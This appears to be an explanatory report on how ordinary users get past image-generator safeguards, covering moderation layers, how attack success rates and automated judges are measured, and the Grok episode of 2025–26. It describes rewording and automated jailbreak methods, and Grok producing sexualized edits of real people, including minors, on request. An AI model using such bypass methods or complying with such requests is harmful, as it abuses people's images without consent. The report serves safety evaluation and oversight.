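# How easily ordinary users can bypass image generator safeguards with natural-language prompts

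## What counts as bypassing a safeguard, and who is an ordinary user?

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. The best-known are commercial services. OpenAI's runs inside ChatGPT, and Google's inside the Gemini app. Both companies also sell other software makers access to their models. OpenAI counts 4 billion images a week across its products, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

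These services forbid some images. Google Cloud's policy for developers, for example, prohibits sexually explicit images, sexual abuse of children, intimate images of people who did not consent, violent extremism, self-harm, hate speech and harassment. Companies use safeguards to enforce such rules. A safeguard is any measure meant to keep a forbidden image from the person who asked for it, such as a prompt filter or an account ban. A violating image is one that breaks the written policy of the service that produced it.

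Published estimates of how often people get a violating image despite safeguards vary widely. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 74 percent for simple changes of wording. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) reran several published attack methods under stricter scoring, and rates that had been as high as roughly 30 percent fell to near zero. Part of the gap comes from how researchers score images, and part from what they count as a bypass and who they assume is attempting it.

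### One prompt, layer by layer

Suppose someone types a sentence into a chat app asking for a picture that the written policy forbids. The policy doesn't block the request by itself, but every later check is an attempt to apply it, and without it nobody could say whether the resulting picture was a violation.

A prompt filter is usually the first software to process a request. Simple filters match keywords, while more elaborate ones use a model to judge the request's meaning. OpenAI seems to have moved toward the second kind during 2026. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), from April, describes classifiers at this stage, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September, describes policy checks by a large language model. Both kinds of filter examine only the request. They can block an openly prohibited request with little computation, before any image exists, but they cannot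 determine what image the words will produce, and the same words can produce a different one each time. Some rules suit this stage well. Google Cloud says it checks the prompt alone for vulgar language and personal information, such as home addresses.

In a conversational service, a language model may then rewrite the request. In an example from OpenAI's guide for developers, a short request for a cat hugging an otter becomes a fuller description with a mood and a style. OpenAI's stated purpose is better pictures, but the generator then works from words the user did not write, which may soften or intensify the request. The rewriting model can draw on the conversation, but it too has no picture to inspect.

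The next safeguard is the generator's own training, which makes prohibited images less likely but doesn't rule them out. Kharlapenko and colleagues describe current commercial generators as trained to avoid prohibited content, in addition to any filters around them. OpenAI's figures for Images 2.0 give some idea of how much this training can matter. The model has a standard mode and a "thinking" mode that reasons before it draws, which OpenAI trained to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture. On prompts OpenAI designed to provoke violations, 22.0 percent of the images generated in standard mode broke the rules before any filtering, compared with 6.7 percent in thinking mode.

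Users can easily mistake this layer for a filter. According to Google Cloud, a refusal by the model in Google's system normally arrives as an ordinary text reply, while a block by a filter comes with a reason code. In the forum post *Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (nano-banana) Safety Filtering Problem*, a developer, TKR_Josh, complained that Google's image model kept refusing after every adjustable filter was off. This is only one report, but it is what one would expect if part of the safeguard is inside the model.

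The service then inspects the finished image. This check has the most direct evidence and can catch an image that came from an innocent-looking prompt. However, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* that a check at this stage works only after the service has done all the computation needed to generate the image, while a check on the prompt has no access to the image as it forms. They propose a detector that stops suspicious images partway through generation, though OpenAI's system cards list no such step.

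OpenAI has published figures on how its checks before and after generation overlap. An automated grader judged 685 images from the standard mode of Images 2.0 to be violations, and OpenAI then determined which check would have stopped each one. The prompt check caught 77.2 percent, the image check 87.3 percent, and the two together 96.1 percent. Both checks would have caught 469 of the images, only the image check 129, and only the prompt check 60, which leaves 27 that would have reached the user. In thinking mode the two checks together caught 87.5 percent, and the prompt check by itself caught less than half. Presumably the violations that remain after better training are less obvious. The grader was itself a model, so all of these figures omit any violation it failed to recognize.

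Even a perfect analysis of a picture's pixels would not show whether the person in it agreed to appear or whether the event it depicts took place.

The last layer, action against accounts, is the only one that can connect a person's repeated attempts, but it generally comes after the fact, when an image may already have been released. OpenAI describes suspensions most concretely for biological misuse, where automated systems and human reviewers look for continuing patterns and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved. Attempts are harder to trace to one person when the user reaches the generator through another company's app. OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that these companies attach a coded identifier for each end user.

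No company publishes the exact design of its safeguards, so Mustafa and colleagues had to draw a generic diagram of a moderated service. When OpenAI blocks a request, it may tell the developer whether the block came at the input or the output and give a broad label such as harassment or violence, but it withholds the internal labels and scores. An outsider who gets a forbidden picture through can show that the whole system failed, but can often only guess which layer failed and why.

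### Bypassed, absent or allowed

People use the word "jailbreak" for almost any unpleasant picture that comes out of a generator. That covers situations with little in common.

OpenAI's guide gives a request for a poster that mocks a coworker as an example of what moderation blocks. If a user rewords that request and gets an equally insulting poster, the user has bypassed a safeguard, because the service produced an image that its rules prohibit and its moderation check was meant to stop.

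Anyone can run an open-weight model without the developer's filters. A user who does this and gets a picture of SpongeBob has not bypassed a safeguard, because the bare model does not block the character. *InGuard* (2026), a paper by Alibaba researchers, lists SpongeBob among five protected cartoon characters that a public service might have to block. The researchers ran prompts from their risky categories (pornography, gore and protected characters) through five open-weight models, and an automated judge flagged between 21.6 and 94.0 percent of the images, depending on category and model. These figures measure what the models draw without filters, so they are not evidence of how well any filter works.

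Sometimes the rules permit an image that looks like a bypass. The *InGuard* benchmark deliberately allows lookalikes, such as a character who resembles a protected robot cat but isn't the same one, so a system that blocked them would be making a mistake. Permission can also depend on settings. Google Cloud's filters for faces and children apply when a developer's settings disallow such images, so one app may block a portrait that another correctly delivers. Researchers who apply their own standards, or use a detector that doesn't account for the policy, will count permitted images as bypasses.

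These distinctions may matter very little to a person the picture harms, but they affect which remedy would work. A better prompt filter at OpenAI does nothing about a model that runs on somebody's own computer, and rewriting the policy would not fix either problem.

### The casual user

An ordinary user uses a public app or website, types prompts in everyday language, writes no code and makes only a few attempts. They may also copy a prompt that someone posted online.

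The phrase "everyday language" in that definition excludes machine-made strings that mean nothing to a human reader. "A few attempts" excludes hobbyists who spend weeks probing one filter, since their persistence makes them count as skilled adversaries even if they write no code. There is no standard cutoff for the number of attempts. Five or ten in an evening is plainly casual and several hundred is not, but the range in between is unavoidably unclear.

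Research on "everyday users" does not always fit this description. Like casual users, Mustafa and colleagues used natural-language prompts, had no access to the models' internals, and ran the commercial systems through public interfaces on default settings. But they are computer scientists who study how filters fail, and they made 150 attempts for each type of rewording on each system. Their results bear on what ordinary language can do, but not on whether an ordinary person would think of the right wording.

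Copying narrows that difference because pasting a prompt takes no skill, even if it may take an inventive person to find a wording that works. Mustafa and colleagues note that online communities often share such prompts. Sharing prompts is normal, and OpenAI made it a product feature in Images 2.5 for legitimate uses. But Kharlapenko and colleagues found that companies have often patched the handwritten prompts that used to work, so a casual user's chances depend partly on how recent the copied prompt is.

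### From asking to automating

A plain request, which openly asks for the forbidden content, takes the least effort. It is also the easiest for a safeguard to catch, because the violation is evident in both the prompt and the resulting image.

Rewording a request takes some thought, since the user writes the prompt by hand, in ordinary language, to make the forbidden content seem acceptable. According to Mustafa and colleagues, such prompts exploit checks that look for explicit terms without understanding enough of the context to recognize what the user wants.

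In an automated attack, a program writes prompts, tests them and improves them over hundreds or thousands of attempts. Kharlapenko and colleagues, for example, gave the RISE system a budget of 2,500 image requests per run to discover promising strategies, then 1,500 more to exploit the best five. A language model that no longer refuses harmful instructions wrote the prompts. These prompts are also in natural language, so RISE differs from a casual user in the number of attempts it makes and its automated process for learning from each failure.

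Rewording and automation are getting harder to tell apart. Anyone can ask a chatbot to suggest another phrasing, and Mustafa and colleagues expect that small language models could easily automate the rewordings they wrote by hand. Someone who tries two phrasings suggested by a chatbot is still a casual user, but the attack is automated once software chooses and sends the next attempt without the person.

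Unrequested violations, where the prompt describes nothing forbidden but the model produces a violating image anyway, do not belong on this scale because the user makes no effort to get one. In the *InGuard* tests, no group of harmless prompts led to flagged images more than 3.2 percent of the time, although the team wrote some of those prompts to be close to a forbidden category. The models had no filters, and some of the flags may be false alarms because the judge was automated. Even a far lower rate would mean many violating images on a service that makes billions of images.

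### Editing a photograph of a real person

Making a picture from text and altering an uploaded photograph pose different problems for a safeguard. To depict a private individual from text alone, the generator would need to have learned that person's face, but a user who uploads a photograph of the person supplies the face directly.

An uploaded photograph may be innocent, and the instruction may be one that a fashion retailer could send, so the abuse is apparent only when the two are considered together. OpenAI therefore lists a joint analysis of uploaded images and prompts for malicious edits, separate from its checks on the prompt and the result. Google Cloud documents a filter for photorealistic celebrities, but that doesn't cover a classmate or a former partner, and no filter can determine from a snapshot whether the person consented. A success rate for text prompts is therefore a poor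 measure of how well a service protects people in uploaded photographs.

### The app and the developer interface

Researchers often test a generator through its developer interface, or API, which lets software send requests to the model. Casual users mostly use the same model through an app. When OpenAI released its first GPT Image model to developers, it said that the same guardrails applied as in ChatGPT, but it also let developers choose between standard and less restrictive filtering. Kharlapenko and colleagues found the looser setting much more permissive. Google also lets developers set the filtering level, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*.

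Some developers report that the API is stricter than the app. One post on OpenAI's forum, *API Issue*, describes requests that failed through the API even on the looser setting but succeeded in ChatGPT. Another, *Vertex API image safety might be bugged*, describes a harmless magazine cover that the Gemini app accepted and Google's API blocked. These are individual complaints and may reflect bugs, but they are enough to make API results an unreliable guide to what the app allows, since the API may be looser or stricter. Some products can't be tested this way at all. Kharlapenko and colleagues left out Midjourney, a popular generator, because it has no public API suited to controlled tests.

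Many people use a generator through an app that another company built on its API. They are casual users, but the filter's strictness depends partly on settings that the app's maker chose and that they never see.

Results also go out of date as companies withdraw models. OpenAI retired DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, the targets of much of the published research, on May 12, 2026, and shut down GPT Image 1 on October 23.

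## How is a success rate measured, and what can distort it?

Researchers measure how often a safeguard fails by sending a set of prompts to a generator and having a judge decide which of the resulting images break the rules. The judge may be a person or a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories. Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tested prompts that yield at least one violating image. Two teams testing the same generator can publish very different rates if they allow a different number of tries, divide by a different total or use a different judge.

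### A share of what?

ASR-1 allows each prompt one image. ASR-N allows N images and counts the prompt as a success if any of them violates the policy:

ASR-N = (prompts with at least one violating image among N) ÷ (all prompts tested)

Mustafa and colleagues report both ASR-1 and ASR-4 for an older open-weight model. Kharlapenko and colleagues request three images per prompt, so their main figures are ASR-3.

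When each prompt is tried several times, the success rate is usually lower per image than per prompt. In one run that Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored, 5 of 75 prompts (6.7 percent) had produced a violation, but only 2.9 percent of the images were violations. Both figures are correct. The per-prompt rate matters to a user who needs only one picture, while the per-image rate matters to a company that wants to know how many violating images it releases. Automated attacks can widen the gap because they may send dozens of calls for every starting prompt. Another run produced 3 violating images in 990 calls, or 0.3 percent. It began with 33 prompts, so if each of the three images came from a different prompt, the same result could also be reported as 9 percent.

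A success rate also depends on whether refused requests are counted. *AnimalFarm* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether generators would produce hateful images with cartoon characters. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned an image for 74.7 percent of the editing requests, and human labellers found hateful content in 91.1 percent of those images, so 68.0 percent of requests produced a hateful image. The gap between the two rates is modest because the model refused only about a quarter of requests. If a generator refused 99 requests out of 100 and the one image it returned was a violation, the rate would be 100 percent of images but 1 percent of requests.

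The success rate per person can differ from the rate per prompt. Suppose 100 people send ten prompts each, and 20 of the 1,000 prompts produce violating images. The rate per prompt is 2 percent. The rate per person is also 2 percent if two people succeeded with all ten of their prompts, but it is 20 percent if 20 people succeeded once each. Most published rates are per prompt or per image, so they can't be used to tell how many casual users would succeed.

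Studies define attack success rate (ASR) differently. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test for language models, defines it as a share of responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most studies count goals, meaning the forbidden things the researchers tried to obtain, although the name suggests a share of attacks. They also found that papers often leave the definition ambiguous.

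### Repeated tries

If every try has the same chance p of producing a violating image, and the tries are independent, the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A success rate that allows many tries can greatly exaggerate what a casual user would achieve. If each try has a 5 percent chance of producing a violating image, a user who makes ten tries has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models, calculates that a 1 percent chance per try becomes about 60 percent after 90 tries and 98 percent after 400. At the same 1 percent chance per try, a user who stops after five has only about a 5 percent chance.

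The formula assumes that all prompts are equally likely to work, but they aren't. Suppose that 5 prompts out of 100 always work and the other 95 never do. ASR-1 and ASR-10 are then both 5 percent, but the formula gives 40 percent for ASR-10. Extra tries don't raise the success rate here because each prompt either works the first time or never works. Applying the formula to an average success rate overstates the result whenever prompts differ in difficulty. Safeguards can easily create such differences. For example, if a prompt filter always returns the same result for the same words, it will block a prompt on every try if it blocks it once.

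Mustafa and colleagues' tests on the open-weight model show how large the error can be. According to one automated checker, their most effective kind of rewording had an ASR-1 of 59.15 percent. The formula predicts an ASR-4 of 97 percent, but they observed 73.55 percent. For a weaker kind of rewording, with an ASR-1 of 17.89 percent, the formula predicts 54.5 percent and they observed 57.58 percent. Differences between prompts can only make the true rate lower than the formula predicts, so the small excess is presumably due to chance.

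Two tests with the same ASR-1 can also have quite different results after many tries. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, sending each request 49 times under each of 49 settings. The average chance of success on a single try stayed near 20 percent except at the most random settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Converting reliably between ASR-1 and ASR-N requires results for individual requests.

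A casual user's tries aren't independent either. People change their wording after a refusal, which may raise or lower their chance of success, and some give up. A company may also suspend an account that keeps sending forbidden requests. The formula gives a rough idea of what persistence can achieve, but researchers would have to observe real users to learn how persistent they are.

### Judges that flag too much or too little

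The crudest judge counts anything other than a refusal as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested language models with an attack that translates requests into less common languages, and this kind of judge gave a success rate of 96.0 percent. A second judge, which also checked whether the answers were specific and convincing, gave 2.7 percent. The researchers reviewed 50 of the answers and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. The equivalent mistake with an image generator is to count every picture that gets past the filters as a success, whatever it shows.

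Researchers describe a judge's mistakes using precision, the share of flagged images that truly violate the policy, and recall, the share of true violations that the judge flags. High recall is not enough by itself, because a judge that flagged every image would have perfect recall without being able to tell violations from acceptable images. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that false alarms directly inflate a success rate. Poor recall means that real successes go uncounted.

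Kharlapenko and colleagues measured both numbers for image judges. Human labellers classified about 1,300 images from several generators as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation, and only explicit violations counted as successes. The team compared these labels with the outputs of four classifiers that earlier studies had used. NudeNet detects nudity, and CLIP-NSFW and Q16 build on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. InternVL2 is a vision-language model, which can answer written questions about an image.

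The fifth judge was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, also a vision-language model. To calibrate it, the team wrote strict criteria for each kind of violation, revised them after looking at false alarms in trial runs, and then froze them. Gemini scored each image from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.7 or more counted as a violation.

The table gives the results for nudity on 189 images from DALL·E 3, 53 of which the human labellers considered explicit. The counts are calculated from the published rates and are approximate.

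| Judge | Images flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 6 | 4 | .67 | .08 |
| CLIP-NSFW | 24 | 6 | .25 | .11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, calibrated | 55 | 37 | .67 | .70 |
| Q16 | 111 | 30 | .27 | .57 |
| InternVL2 | 120 | 42 | .35 | .79 |

The human labels give a violation rate of 28 percent for this sample, compared with 3 percent from NudeNet and 63 percent from InternVL2. NudeNet was usually right when it flagged an image, but it missed 49 of the 53 violations. InternVL2 found most of the violations but also flagged about 57 percent of the images that the labellers had not considered explicit. Gemini's 29 percent is close to the human figure partly because its false alarms and misses cancelled out. None of these percentages estimates how often DALL·E 3 produces nudity, because the team chose many images with high scores to test the judges on hard cases.

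The cutoff matters almost as much as the choice of judge. In a larger set of 582 sexual-content images, people had labelled 37 percent as explicit. Gemini's published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 60 percent of all the images with a cutoff of 0.5, and about 15 percent with a cutoff of 0.8. Dropping images that a judge doesn't score can also distort the success rate, because a study could lose some of its clearest violations. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused or failed to score roughly four in ten of these images.

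A judge can also be better at recognizing violations from one generator than from another. NudeNet detected 55 percent of the images containing nudity from Leonardo.ai, a commercial service, but only 5 percent of those from Google's Nano Banana 2. Comparing the two with NudeNet would therefore exaggerate Leonardo.ai's failure rate relative to Google's. Chouldechova and colleagues show that this can happen even when the judge is equally accurate on both systems. In their example, two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, but it overcounts one system's failures and undercounts the other's, so the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent.

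Repeated tries magnify false alarms just as they magnify real successes. Nguyen and colleagues describe a judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable outputs. If each request gets 50 tries and the errors are independent, the judge will report a success for 39.5 percent of requests even when none has succeeded. Automated attacks that use the judge's verdicts to improve their prompts are especially vulnerable to this problem, since they may end up optimizing for outputs that the judge wrongly flags. Kharlapenko and colleagues saw this happen with NudeNet, and their main results count only violations that people confirmed.

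### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A researcher who knows a judge's precision and recall can estimate the true share of violations from the share that the judge flagged. Multiplying by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the violations that the judge missed:

true share = share flagged × precision ÷ recall

Suppose InternVL2 flags 30 percent of the images in a new test. If its precision (0.35) and recall (0.79) were the same as on the DALL·E 3 sample, the true share would be 0.30 × 0.35 ÷ 0.79, or about 13 percent, which is less than half the flagged share.

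This works only if precision and recall are the same in the new sample. Precision often isn't, because it depends on how common violations are. In the DALL·E 3 sample, Gemini flagged 70 percent of the violations and about 13 percent of the other images. Two-thirds of its flags were correct because violations were common. If those two rates held in a sample of 1,000 images with only 20 violations, Gemini would flag 14 violations and about 130 acceptable images, and its precision would fall from .67 to about .10. An automated count becomes less trustworthy as the true rate falls, which is a good reason for people to check the flagged images when a system rarely fails.

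Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction, which avoids precision. It uses recall and specificity, the share of acceptable images that the judge correctly passes:

true share = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Recall and specificity don't depend directly on how common violations are, so they are more likely to carry over to a new sample. They can still change if the new images are easier or harder to judge.

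InternVL2 wrongly flagged 57 percent of the acceptable images in the DALL·E 3 sample, a specificity of .43. A judge with that error rate would flag more than half of any large sample, even one with no violations, and the second formula turns a flagged share of 30 percent into a negative number. If InternVL2 flagged only 30 percent of a new set, the new images must differ from the ones used to test it, perhaps because more of them are obviously harmless. The estimate of 13 percent might still be right, but checking it requires people to label some of the new images.

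Weak judges also make the second formula unstable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that errors grow as the denominator shrinks. For InternVL2 on DALL·E 3, the denominator is about .22, so a one-percentage-point change in the share flagged moves the estimate by almost five points. For Gemini, the same change moves it by less than two. Fiedler also found that correcting one model's results with judge error rates measured on another can reverse which model appears better.

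For most of their results outside nudity, Kharlapenko and colleagues multiply the success rate by precision but do not divide by recall, so the adjusted figures leave out violations that Gemini missed.

### When people disagree about the picture

All of these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people often disagree about whether an image is a violation. Researchers commonly measure agreement among several labellers with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

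kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kharlapenko and colleagues' labellers reached .46 to .57 for nudity, depending on the generator. For the other categories on DALL·E 3, kappa was .38 for self-injury, .37 for graphic violence, .34 for suicide and .24 for hate. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) gives the conventional scale for a closely related statistic, in which .41 to .60 is moderate agreement and .21 to .40 is fair.

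Rates for hate and self-harm are therefore much less certain than their decimal places suggest. Another group of labellers could label the same images and get a noticeably different rate without either group making a mistake, so a difference of a few points between two systems means little in these categories. Low agreement between labellers also makes it hard to measure the automated judge's accuracy. Gemini's precision for hate on DALL·E 3 was .47, but some of its apparent false alarms are probably images that reasonable people would disagree about.

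Several features of the test may have lowered agreement. The labellers chose among three options, so two people who both found an image objectionable counted as disagreeing if one called it borderline and the other explicit. The labellers received no detailed rules or examples. The nudity sample also contained unusually many difficult images.

Clearer instructions may help labellers agree. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, labellers with a background in AI safety followed written guidelines, and their agreement reached .81 on one set of judgments and .69 on another. The images and questions were different, so the guidelines may not explain all of the improvement. Agreement was lowest for malicious edits, because an edited picture doesn't always show what was harmful about the change.

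Kappa can be low even when labellers rarely disagree, because they will often agree by chance if nearly all images belong to one category. Chu and colleagues' labellers agreed on 96.0 percent of images, but 95.9 percent of the images were hateful. Two people assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about 92 percent of the time, so kappa is only about 0.5. A study should report raw agreement, kappa and the share of images in each category.

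The choice of labellers can also bias the results. Kharlapenko and colleagues used members of their own team, who had an interest in the outcome because labelling earlier attack methods strictly or RISE generously would favour RISE. Nothing suggests that they labelled dishonestly, but outside labellers would have made the results more convincing. For hate and suicide on the newer generators, only one person labelled the images, so agreement between labellers cannot be measured. Precision for each of these runs is based on just 30 high-scoring images. If 18 of 30 flags are correct, precision is .60, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about .42 to .75.

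### What a study needs to report

A success rate can say something about casual users only if the study also reports the following:

- Who wrote the prompts, and how the researchers chose them. When Kharlapenko and colleagues gave one automated method simpler starting prompts in place of its handwritten ones, its confirmed successes disappeared.

- How many tries each prompt and each person had, and when they stopped. Mustafa and colleagues do not say how many images each prompt received on the commercial systems, so their rates for those systems are hard to compare with an ASR-1 or an ASR-4. The size of the test matters too. Even if none of 75 prompts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as about 4 percent.

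- Which interface the researchers used, and with which settings, since an app and a developer interface may filter differently.

- The date of the test and the version of the model, since a rate can be out of date before the paper appears.

- Which policy the judge applied. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly forbidden political requests from an earlier study of language models against OpenAI's policy. Answering them would have clearly broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline.

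- How often plain requests succeed with the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that if an attack gets five tries per request, researchers should also send the unchanged request five times. Otherwise they may credit clever wording with what persistence achieved. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 up to 50 times each at a very random setting, and 83 percent succeeded at least once. The earlier study that supplied the requests had reported 31 percent for a single try and 88 percent for the best of 17 attack methods, although it used a different judge.

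## What happens when people simply ask?

Plain requests have sometimes worked on a large scale, even though they should be the easiest kind to block. The largest body of evidence comes from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Smaller tests cover ChatGPT, Gemini and the free image editors on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Nearly all of the evidence concerns edits to photos of people.

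### Grok, December 2025 to January 2026

xAI had marketed Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and in August 2025 it added a mode for adult content to Grok's website. That month several advocacy groups warned the company in a letter that its image generator could easily become a tool for undressing people. In December xAI opened image generation and editing to all users. Late in the month X added an "edit image" button, DW reported. Users could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted, and the account would publish the result as a reply.

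On December 31, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about 14 times as many.

Reuters reporters watched public requests to Grok on X for ten minutes on January 2 and counted 102 attempts to edit photographs of people to put them in bikinis. Most of the targets were young women. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases and partly complied in seven more, a success rate of at least 27 percent if partial compliance counts (*Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women*, 2026).

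This figure is unusual because it comes from requests that real users made on a live product, but it is weak evidence. Most of the requests disappeared from X within 90 minutes, so the reporters may have missed some results. They also saw only a small part of the traffic. They found 28 altered pictures, while later estimates put Grok's average output at about 1,900 sexualized images every ten minutes. Nobody knows whether the requests they saw were typical.

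X limited image generation to paying subscribers on January 8 or 9 (accounts differ). AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from a European non-profit, reports that verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The limit considerably reduced the number of images, but it did not restrict what subscribers could request.

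Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. On January 14 or 15, X announced that Grok's public account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. The images had apparently begun to change slightly earlier. AI Forensics found people in "minimal attire", such as underwear or swimwear, in about half of the images it collected in late December but in fewer than 10 percent by January 13 and 14, and took the drop as a sign that X had added some safeguards. Conger and colleagues found that after the announcement the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

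### How many images, and of what?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. CCDH randomly sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. It classified 12,995 of the sample, or 65 percent, as sexualized, and 101 as sexualized images of children. It then applied those shares to all 4.6 million. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the results as 3,002,712 sexualized images, of which 23,338 were likely to show children.

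Those totals are much less exact than they look. Calculated from the counts, the sampling error for the overall share is about 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images, either way at the 95 percent confidence level. The estimate for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 pictures, and the same calculation gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Mistakes by the classifier could matter more than sampling. CCDH used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, which had an F1 score of 95 percent according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

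F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An F1 of .95 doesn't show whether the model flagged too many images or too few. If it caught every sexualized image, its precision would be about .90, and the true share would be 59 percent. If it made no false alarms, its recall would be about .90, and the true share would be 72 percent. The total could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million images, a range about ten times as wide as the one from sampling. This range assumes that the score describes how well the model recognized sexualized images in this sample. For the pictures of children, people checked every image the model had flagged. They could remove false alarms this way but not find images the model had missed, so the count of 101 is more likely to be too low than too high.

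The estimate depends most on how CCDH defined a sexualized image. It counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images of people in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, and images showing sexual fluids. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out that CCDH did not examine the prompts. The total therefore includes users' edits of their own pictures and images of people Grok invented from text, as well as photographs of strangers that users altered without permission. Red Hot Cyber's article calls all 3 million images "sexually explicit", which the definition does not support.

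Conger and colleagues made a narrower estimate. They used one model to identify images containing women among 525,000 images from the first week of January and another to flag which of those were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41 percent of images were sexual images of women, or at least 1.8 million overall.

AI Forensics published the earliest of these analyses, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on January 5. It covers 20,000 images made for about 8,500 users between December 25 and January 1. A Google model classified 53 percent of the images as showing someone in minimal attire, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar results. About 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, but most of them were not in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked this group by hand and identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire.

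Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. AI Forensics' own policy brief later described all of them as requests for images, but in the original study a language model classified at least a quarter of them that way, and many of the others asked Grok a question. Dividing the number of sexualized images by 50,000 would not give a success rate, because many of the posts weren't image requests and the images came from a separate sample.

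| Estimate | Dates | What counted | Share of images | Projected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | Dec. 25 – Jan. 1 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | None |
| CCDH | Dec. 29 – Jan. 8 | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |
| Conger and colleagues | Dec. 31 – Jan. 8 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% | At least 1.8 million |

Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed the Grok account for 24 hours in early January and identified about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. CCDH's total works out to an average of about 11,400 an hour. Different definitions probably explain some of the gap, and daily changes in traffic may also contribute.

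All of these figures count images Grok posted, so they don't show how often it complied with requests. A generator that refused nine requests out of ten could still produce millions of forbidden pictures if enough people asked. But thousands of people got such pictures within days, so doing it took no unusual ability. The figures exist only because Grok published its images. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can randomly sample what ChatGPT or Gemini produces in private conversations.

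### Did Grok's users bypass anything?

AI Forensics' policy brief concludes that users had no need to get around the system because simple, direct requests worked, including requests for other kinds of forbidden images. Bouchaud found Nazi symbols and Islamic State propaganda among the pictures, and some requests were so explicit that even a basic prompt filter should have caught them.

Grok did have some limits. In the seven cases of partial compliance that Reuters saw, it sometimes stripped a woman down to her underwear but went no further. The public account also produced far less explicit material than Grok's separate website, where AI Forensics found full nudity and sexual acts. The account apparently had some safeguard against nudity but little or none against near-nudity, so requests for a bikini didn't trigger it.

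It is now for the courts to decide whether xAI meant to block such pictures. X said in January that it still had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation, nonconsensual nudity and unwanted sexual content. If that was the policy, a safeguard was missing, and the gap is indisputable for images of children. Grok's account posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", but a chatbot's post is poor evidence of what its engineers knew.

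Virginia and Oregon argue that the company never intended to have effective safeguards. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the two states sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. Virginia's complaint alleges that the companies removed industry-standard protections to attract users, and it cites published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent". xAI, now SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such images have no place in Grok. It said it acts against accounts that try to break its safeguards and adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

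Some users did bypass safeguards. Virginia alleges that people openly traded prompts for getting around Grok's limits and that the companies were slow to respond. But the published counts don't separate images made by bypassing safeguards from those users got by asking directly, which the Reuters tally suggests was common.

### The Reuters tests after the curbs

X's January announcement made a more controlled test possible. Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told the chatbot that the people shown had not consented, and in some cases that these people were shy or had suffered abuse. The pictures were the reporters' own, so the test harmed no outsider.

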